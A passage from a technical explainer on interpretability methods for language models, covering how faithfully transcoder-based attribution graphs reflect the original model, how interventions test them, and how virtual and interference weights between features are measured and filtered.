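The margin graph did worse than predicting no change, but so did using the true activations, so the main problem seems to be the fixed error term. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes abruptly, even if the model's activity hardly changes. The part of the reconstruction due to switching features typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activity. In the real model, the error term changes at the same time and cancels the excess. The standard graph leaves out most of the jump, so it has less excess to cancel.

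Local replacement models also keep their error terms fixed, so they could have the same problem when an intervention switches features on or off. But Li's result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs. Li dropped a second task, which required repeating an earlier pattern, because Pythia-70M performed too poorly on it.

The margin graph has practical limits too. When Li ablated 16 features together on the same pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Using integrated gradients to predict the preactivations and then applying the TopK rule reduced the error to 0.124. For 48 interventions at one token, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, while rerunning the layer for every intervention took 2.9 milliseconds and gave exact activations. Li recommends rerunning the layer for anyone who only needs the new activations.

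### Graphs from different training runs

Features just below the cutoff also complicate comparisons between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Li trained SAEs from six seeds and wrote each feature vector of one SAE as a combination of at most 32 vectors from another, to translate graphs between them. For the features active in the first SAE, the translation reproduced 85% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights, when it could use every feature of the second SAE, and 47% when it could use only the second SAE's active features.

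Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of this loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore look more different than they are, because a feature just above the cutoff in one may correspond to features just below it in the other.

### What carries over to JumpReLU transcoders

Li did not test transcoders, JumpReLU dictionaries or any model larger than Pythia-160M. The results apply most directly to graphs with TopK features, which circuit-tracer now supports. Even in those graphs, however, a transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output rather than the residual stream.

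The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained use JumpReLU. Like a TopK feature, a JumpReLU feature jumps when it switches on, in this case from zero to its threshold. But the number of active JumpReLU features isn't fixed, so B's fall wouldn't help C become active as it does in the TopK example. C would have to cross its own threshold. Switches may therefore be less frequent than in Li's experiments, and their effect would depend on how high the thresholds are compared with typical activations.

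The case studies also used much stronger interventions than those behind Li's error figures. Setting a feature to several times its normal value, or to a negative multiple, makes later features more likely to cross their thresholds. In Li's experiments, multiplying a TopK feature by four changed the set of active features at the next layer in 95% to 99% of cases.

The edges are less of a problem in transcoder graphs than in Li's graphs, because they are exact for direct effects on preactivations within the local replacement model. Reapplying each feature's threshold layer by layer would give the right activations for that model, as long as the calculation included features that were inactive on the original prompt. The original model could still respond differently, because its attention patterns and error terms would also change.

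## Testing whether the graph matches the model's own mechanism

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, but researchers want to explain the original model. The argument that connects the two has a gap:

1. The transcoders, with their errors added back, reproduce the original model's activations on the prompt.
2. The graph correctly describes how the features produce these activations.
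3. Therefore, the graph describes how the original model produces them.

An attribution graph explains the original model only if the replacement model works in the same way, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation based on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is first of all an explanation of the replacement. Comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output in every test.

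Transcoders have to match more than the model's final output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains that every transcoder step has to predict the model's true activations after a single nonlinearity, which leaves less room for a different mechanism. Similarly, if two sorting algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still fit its training text perfectly with a different function.

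Researchers therefore test the missing premise by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

### Changing a cross-layer feature

A CLT feature writes to several layers, so changing it in the original model by subtracting its output from each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose the first MLP writes 1 to the residual stream, and the second MLP copies the first one's output, so it also writes 1. A single CLT feature could represent both outputs. Removing that feature by subtracting 1 at each layer makes the first output 0. The second MLP copies that 0, and subtracting 1 from it gives −1 instead of the correct 0.

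*Constrained patching* avoids this problem. The researchers choose a range of layers, calculate what each MLP in that range should output with the feature changed, and fix the outputs at those values. Later layers run as usual.

| Intervention | First MLP | Second MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracting the feature at each layer as the model runs | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Constrained patching of both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
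| Constrained patching of the first layer only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching only the first layer is more informative here than patching both, even though the totals are the same. The second MLP then computes its own output, so the 0 shows that it depends on the first MLP. If it had used other information in the residual stream, it would still have written 1. Patching a wider range of layers removes more of a feature's output but leaves fewer layers to compute their own outputs. If the range included every layer, the experiment would not test the model's response at all.

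The alternative, *iterative patching*, recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, so a change in one feature can affect others there. This captures more of a feature's effect, but only as the replacement model predicts it, and errors can build up as the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs because it limits these indirect effects. Their tests, like the graphs, hold attention patterns fixed, so both miss effects that occur through changes in those patterns.

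### Why direct edges almost always pass

Interventions are a weak test of direct edges. An edge equals the source's activation times a fixed weight for the paths through the residual stream and frozen attention heads. If researchers suppress the source in the original model and keep the same attention patterns, the target's preactivation changes by almost exactly this amount. This test repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so even a dictionary of arbitrary directions, unrelated to anything the model uses, would pass.

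Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges, and certain to when the patched range extends to the layer where the target reads. The real test is the effect further downstream. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A weakens B automatically, but whether C and the token also change depends on how the original model's MLPs respond.

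In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features disappeared when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. To the extent that direct edges caused this, it is weak evidence about the model. The model's answer also changed from Austin to the capitals of other states, which is better evidence.

Other choices make the tests in the case studies less demanding than they may seem. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect.

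Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that the features play the expected roles but that the interventions capture only part of the mechanism. For example, if features carried 60% of the information about Texas and error terms carried 40%, setting the features to zero would leave 0.4 of the original signal. Reversing their sign would bring the signal to −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. However, a separate mechanism missing from the graph could also supply the remaining 40%, so the need for strong interventions doesn't show which explanation is right.

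### How closely the two models agree

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, using constrained patching over three layers, and compared the relative change in each later feature with the graph's estimate of the ablated feature's influence on it. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

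The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features an ablation will affect most. But a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effect sizes are right, and influence doesn't distinguish positive from negative effects. The 0.72 correlation also includes pairs connected by direct edges, which should agree almost automatically.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model at a single token, with attention fixed, and compared the resulting changes in activity at each later layer. They either altered a feature in an earlier layer or added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream.

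One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A prediction of no change would have an error of 1. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the length of the predicted change. If these averages describe a typical case, most of the early error comes from the direction of the predicted change rather than its length.

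The original model and the local replacement model diverge much further over later layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, while errors in size can become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales the residual stream after an intervention, while the local replacement model keeps the old scaling factors.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of changes, and their errors in the size of changes grew more. This is direct evidence that a better reconstruction is not necessarily closer to the model's own mechanism.

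Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) were about as good as CLTs at predicting directions. Their errors were smaller one layer after the intervention, but the largest PLTs' errors grew slightly faster over several layers. For both kinds of dictionary, a claim about one or two steps is better supported than a detailed chain through the whole model. The graph may still correctly predict that suppressing a concept will change the answer, even if it gets the size of many intermediate effects wrong.

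### A transcoder that memorises an input

In a deliberately simple case, Olah showed how a transcoder can be accurate but unfaithful. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned this solution. Olah then replaced about 5% of the inputs with the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detects this point and writes it to the output:

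$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original network processes $p$ like any other input, so this feature doesn't correspond to anything in the network. The feature appears because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three on an input that occurs often.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$, the feature gives the correct output of 1 in each of the first three positions. If $x_1$ falls to 0.5, the original gives $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the transcoder gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. An attribution graph based on this transcoder would wrongly show all three outputs depending on all three inputs.

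For addition, attribution graphs may similarly describe each sum correctly but miss the structure that connects all the sums. The replication report on Neuronpedia cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs.

Olah's proposed remedy is to make the transcoder match the MLP's Jacobian, or table of derivatives. At $p$, the original's Jacobian for the first three positions is the identity matrix, while the memorising feature's is a matrix of ones. The training loss gets an extra term,

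$$\big\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\big\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. Calculating it in full would be very expensive, but one can estimate it by multiplying both matrices by random vectors and comparing the results. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

Olah does not think real transcoders should match the Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the MLP's derivatives will include effects unrelated to that feature. A transcoder might also learn to match the derivatives by using features that have large weights but are barely active.

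*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how well existing transcoders match these derivatives by flattening each Jacobian into a vector and calculating the cosine similarity. In Olah's example, the similarity over the first three positions would be about 0.58. For a public transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3, and almost all of that came from features whose encoder and decoder closely match those of a single neuron. The other features alone scored about 0.05.

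These low scores suggest that the transcoder responds to small changes quite differently from the MLP. They do not show how much of the difference matters, because superposition would lower the score even for a good transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoder and the MLP respond differently to larger interventions, such as ablating a feature.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

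The risk that CLTs skip steps is real, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates with a small network whose mechanism is known. Each input is 1 or −1, and the network determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

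and the second combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, one of $g$ and $h$ is 1. The output $i$ is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its first-layer features wrote the second layer's output directly. For example, a feature could compute

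$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

which is 1 when $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Four features like this, one for each combination in which both pairs differ, add up to $i$. The CLT thus replaces a two-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. PLTs trained on the same network kept the second step, since a PLT feature cannot write to a later layer.

Intervening on the intermediate values reveals the difference. With $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, the first layer gives $e = g = 1$, so $i = 1$. Setting $e$ to 0 makes the original output 0, but the one-step features still give 1 because they don't depend on $e$. An input outside the training data can also reveal the difference. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original outputs 1, but the four features add up to 0.

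The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it costs little for an active feature to write to additional layers. In the usual penalty, the cost of a feature is the tanh of a constant times its activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. Suppose the constant times the activation is 1 and each decoder vector has a length of 1:

| Features used | Calculation | Cost |
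|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | tanh(1) | 0.76 |
| One feature writing to four layers | tanh(√4) | 0.96 |
| Four features, each writing to one layer | 4 × tanh(1) | 3.05 |

Writing to three more layers adds only 0.20 to the penalty on a feature that is already active, while three new features would add 2.28. The TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so it does not penalize the additional decoder vectors.

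The same problem may occur in a language model given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", since the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features appears only in the PLT graph.

Unlike in the Boolean network, the true mechanism here is unknown. If the model is only amplifying the same information, the CLT graph is a reasonable simplification. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also avoids the risk that a chain breaks because one PLT lacks the right feature. One could test whether the exchange is real by suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model and checking whether Copenhagen features weaken in later layers.

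Evidence from other language models is suggestive but preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers who built the Boolean network found that a CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained together in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

They also compared graphs of how Gemma 2 2B completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". In the PLT graph, general features for present-tense verbs contribute to the answer. The CLT graph mainly connects early features for particular tokens to the output, as if the model had memorised the text. When the researchers suppressed the PLT's verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model therefore seems to use general information that the CLT graph leaves out, but this does not show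 that the rest of the PLT graph is correct.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found another warning sign in public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron's, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. It could also mean that these features represent combinations of many neurons.

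One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and measuring the length of the result. Another is to let features write only to nearby layers. The researchers proposed both ideas without testing them. The first would make little difference if the tanh still applied to the total. In the table's example, the penalty for writing to four layers would rise only from 0.96 to tanh(4), or about 1.00. Applying the tanh separately to each layer would raise it to 3.05, the same as the penalty for using four features. Limiting how far a feature can write would prevent long shortcuts, but not short ones like the one in the Boolean network.

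### Comparing the results with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research also needs statistical controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features and plausible circuits in neural networks with random weights.

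A simple control is to apply the same method to the trained network and to many copies with randomised weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ is the score for randomised copy $b$, the p-value from $B$ copies is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If none of 20 copies scores that well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

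Comparing a model with randomised copies of itself can change the conclusion. Linear probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings, and the random layers preserved it.

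Ameisen and colleagues did not compare their rank correlation of 0.72 with a random baseline. Transcoders trained on a random network would also produce graphs whose direct edges pass intervention tests almost automatically. Measuring the correlation in those graphs would show how much of the 0.72 comes from the method itself. This control would take a lot of compute because the transcoders would have to be retrained, though many other controls take little.

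As a control for a swap experiment, researchers could insert random features at the same strength and count how often the model gives the predicted answer. Random features seem unlikely to change "Austin" to "Sacramento" often, so the best swap results would probably hold up. The control matters more when the only result is that suppressing some features made the correct answer less likely, since many unrelated changes could do that.

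Random networks do not help one choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a version of the OR example in which $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$. A circuit with only $A$ or only $B$ is as faithful as one with both, and choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Intervening on $A$ and $B$ separately distinguishes the three circuits. If $X = 0$ and one sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, so only the circuit with both is correct.

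In a large model, researchers may not know which intervention would separate the explanations. The paper recommends that they then report every explanation still consistent with the evidence. For attribution graphs, this would mean publishing both the CLT and the PLT accounts of the Copenhagen prompt until an experiment rules one out.

The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use attribution graphs this way, so the graphs may not need a significance test. But the interventions that researchers present as confirmation need suitable controls.

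## Weights between features that hold on every input

An attribution graph explains a model's output on only one prompt, even if it passes every intervention test. To find out what else would activate a feature, researchers can look at connections that hold across inputs. Ameisen and colleagues report that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such connections link "harmful request" features to features for many specific kinds of harm.

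The long-term aim of circuits research, in their view, is a set of interpretable features joined by interpretable edges that hold on every input. Such a set could also help people decide where to intervene in a model. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

### The virtual weight

The part of an edge that stays the same on every input is called a *virtual weight*. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$, it is the inner product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector:

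$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target reads from the stream. Suppose the source is in layer 3 and the target in layer 6. If the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have inner products of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1 with the target's encoder, the virtual weight is 0.6.

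On a given prompt, the edge between two features on the same token is the source's activation times this weight, plus whatever reaches the target through attention:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s V_{st} + a_s \sum_{p} \alpha_p V_{st}^{\,p}$$

Here $p$ runs over the paths through attention heads, $\alpha_p$ is the product of the attention weights along a path, and $V_{st}^{\,p}$ is the inner product after the heads on that path have transformed the decoder vector. If the source has an activation of 5, the first term is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Suppose there is also one path through a head, with $V_{st}^{\,p} = 0.5$. The edge is then 3.5 if the head's attention weight is 0.2, and 5 if it is 0.8.

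Virtual weights therefore leave out everything that depends on attention, including all connections between features on different tokens. One could also calculate a fixed weight for each head, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it would be of little use unless one knew when the head attends from one token to the other. It would also miss connections that pass through several heads in sequence.

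### The circuit for 36 + 59

Addition is the clearest case for comparing a graph for one prompt with the weights behind it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the model completed it with "95". In the graph, one path computes the last digit of the sum and another estimates its size.

On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the magnitude path, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. Of the numbers within five of 92, only 95 ends in 5, so the two paths together determine the answer.

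The model needs a step between the digits and the sum because of how features are computed. With attention fixed, a feature's preactivation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Writing $f(x, y)$ for the preactivation on $x + y$, it follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have both values on the left above its threshold, so at least one value on the right would be above it too. The feature would then also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. So a feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, but it can detect one particular pair of digits, and later features can combine several such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs *lookup table* features because they work like entries in a memorised addition table.

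To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its value. Suppressing either last-digit feature suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "_9" should then have given 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

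### The weights behind 10,000 sums

The graph for 36 + 59 does not show whether the model would add 47 and 38 the same way. To find out, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least ten prompts and examined the virtual weights among them.

The weights show a more general version of the circuit in the graph for 36 + 59. Features for particular numbers connect to lookup table features, which connect to features for properties of the sum. For example, the features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from both "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8". The graph for 36 + 59 could not include the second connection, because "_7 + _8" is inactive on that prompt. The weights also show that features often promote an answer before the calculation is complete. The "_6 + _9" feature directly raises the scores of numbers ending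 in 5, and features for approximate size raise the scores of numbers in the right range. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

Much of this clarity comes from the narrow domain. Researchers know exactly which pairs of numbers activate each feature, so they can check whether a connection makes sense. For example, "_6 + _9" should have a positive weight to "the sum ends in 5" but not to "the sum ends in 8".

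The restriction also removes almost all the other connections. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on these sums, which gives at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for all 10 million features in that model's largest dictionary. The model's addition features are less precise than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be why it gets 98.6% of the sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

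The local graph is still needed because the virtual weights don't show how attention brings the digits of both numbers to the equals sign, where the model adds them. The weights also belong to the transcoder, so a connection can be the same on every input and still differ from the original model's mechanism.

### Interference weights

Outside such a narrow domain, virtual weights are much harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Its largest virtual weights connect it to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, but also to many features with no clear relation to games.

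The likely cause is that millions of features interact through a stream with far fewer dimensions. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.02. But the largest inner product between one direction and 10 million random ones is likely to be about 0.12. A useful connection with a weight of 0.1 could therefore rank below some connections that arise by chance.

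Researchers call such accidental connections *interference weights*. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each feature is active on 2% of inputs. The matrix $U = W^\top W$ contains the 10,000 virtual weights from every input feature to every output feature. Since the network only has to reproduce its input, the ideal $U$ would be the identity matrix, which has rank 100, but $U$ can have a rank of at most 20.

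This forces a minimum amount of interference on the network. If all the diagonal entries of $U$ equal 1, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The diagonal accounts for 100, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 weights. Those weights must therefore have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2, although they should all be zero. The network can still work with this interference because only two features are active on a typical input.

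Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the network would have if it had enough dimensions. By this definition, a weight of 0.7 that should have been 1 contains −0.3 of interference. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it would leave the loss unchanged or reduce it. A weight of 0.7 that lowers the loss is then real, even if it is too small.

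Comparing two networks trained from different random seeds also helps separate real weights from interference weights. In this toy model, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. To make this comparison with language models, researchers would first have to match the features of one model to those of the other.

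Real and interference weights seem to overlap in size in language models, so ignoring all small weights would not fully separate them. Because the first toy model might suggest that this simpler method works, Olah and colleagues built a second one, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of connections to learn. Real and interference weights overlapped in size in that network too.

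There is indirect evidence of interference in the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features involved in addition and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. In these pairs, the source feature almost certainly never affected the target on that text, though it might have in a larger sample. Large negative weights are more ambiguous, because the two features may never be active together as a result of one suppressing the other.

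### Weighting by co-activation

If interference weights mostly join features that are never active together, one can filter them out by measuring how often features are. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) averages the source's contribution over a large dataset, counting only tokens where the target is active. With source $i$ and target $j$,

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

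The *target-weighted* version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Ameisen and colleagues introduced TWERA because weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning. TWERA also avoids the low scores that ERA gives to a rare target's inputs even when they fully explain its activity. For example, if the target is active on one token in 1,000, always with a value of 1, and the source always has a value of 2 on those tokens, ERA multiplies the virtual weight by 0.002, while TWERA multiplies it by 2.

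Three invented connections show how TWERA can change a ranking:

| Virtual weight | Co-activation factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 |

The first two connections have equal virtual weights, but the features in the first are never active together, so TWERA removes it, as intended. The third connection has the smallest weight but the highest score. Its factor of 40 means the source's activation averages 40 when the target is active, which could happen if the source is strongly active on almost all text.

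TWERA made the strongest connections of the feature for names of games much easier to interpret. The other feature for names of games and the one for ultimate frisbee remained near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. But Ameisen and colleagues also found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores, so the method does more than remove interference. For these connections, the ranking mostly reflects which features tend to occur together, which they could do even if neither affects the other much. *Circuit Insights* adds that the scores depend on the dataset.

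TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives their connection a score of zero. The connection from "known answer" to "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would largely disappear for this reason. Graphs that include only active features have a similar limitation.

*Circuit Insights* proposes a different filter, called WeightLens, which needs no dataset. It keeps a connection only if its weight is an outlier, at least three standard deviations from the mean of the weights it is compared with. It uses these connections to guess which tokens activate a feature, then runs the model on those tokens to check. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions were as good as or better than those based on a feature's activations. The weights alone can be misleading for features that depend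 on context. WeightLens also can't run the same check on whether a feature promotes the tokens to which it has large weights.

### Measuring the weights of a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) was the first paper to identify particular interference weights in a trained language model by measuring their effect on the loss. The model is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so each virtual weight is a product of matrices.

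They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model's MLP and wrote out every virtual weight. The input to the rewritten model is one of 4,096 tokens together with one of 1,024 positions, which gives 5,120 possible sources:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output logits | 21 million |
| Input to features | 21 million |
| Features to output logits | 17 million |
| Input through four heads to output logits | 84 million |
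| Input through four heads to features | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention, four heads | 105 million |
| **Total** | **331 million** |

The rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original once the transcoder's error is added back. It has over 100 times as many weights because each pair of features has its own weight instead of sharing the residual stream.

The study's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

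To judge such weights, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the token has almost no chance of coming next. Suppose two weights come from a source that is active on one token in 1,000, with $s = 1$. One weight is 3, but its target has a probability of only 0.00001 when the source is active. The other is 2, and its target has a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness is about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$, so the smaller weight is over 9,000 times as effective.

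A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when one removes it. For weights to a logit, there is an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbb{1}(j = t)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the token that actually comes next. The first term is negative for a positive weight, because the weight takes probability away from all other tokens. The second term is the benefit when $j$ is the right token. Since "utions" never follows "IN", only the first term remains, and the weight can only increase the loss. The increase is very small, because other paths through the model already make "utions" unlikely. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. "T" does follow "IN" more often than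 "E" does.

### Large weights that help and large weights that mislead

Some large weights are helpful rather than interference. One feature in the small model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are among its most helpful, so sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. In contrast, a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

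A third feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel. The large weights therefore don't show that the feature detects where a token is in the text. The direct weight from the line-break token is unremarkable.

The most effective weights were negative ones from whitespace tokens other than line breaks. In code, line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input through attention. Because of the negative weights, other whitespace needs much more of this input to activate the feature, so the feature responds mainly to line breaks. TWERA would tend to miss these weights, because the feature is usually off when they matter. Turner and colleagues could find them because their measure compares the feature's activation with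 and without each weight, even if the weight switches the feature off.

They sampled 1,111 weights from across the whole model. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups in the table, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training should produce this pattern, since it corrects a harmful weight only to the extent that the weight affects the output.

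### How many weights remain

Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), which corresponds to giving the right token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights rather than the least effective ones raised the loss far more.

However, 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance was much worse.

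A better filter would probably not solve the problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. But 2.43% is about 8 million weights, more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. The estimates also add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

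Turner and colleagues think the features are the main obstacle. If 1,000 tokens that end a word all promote the same 1,000 tokens that begin one, connecting them directly takes a million weights. Connecting them through a single intermediate feature for "the word has ended" would take only 2,000. So the same computation can be dense in one set of features and sparse in another. Turner and colleagues can't tell from their study whether a sparse set exists for this model. Several features in their transcoder also have more than one meaning, which could make the connections look more tangled than they are.

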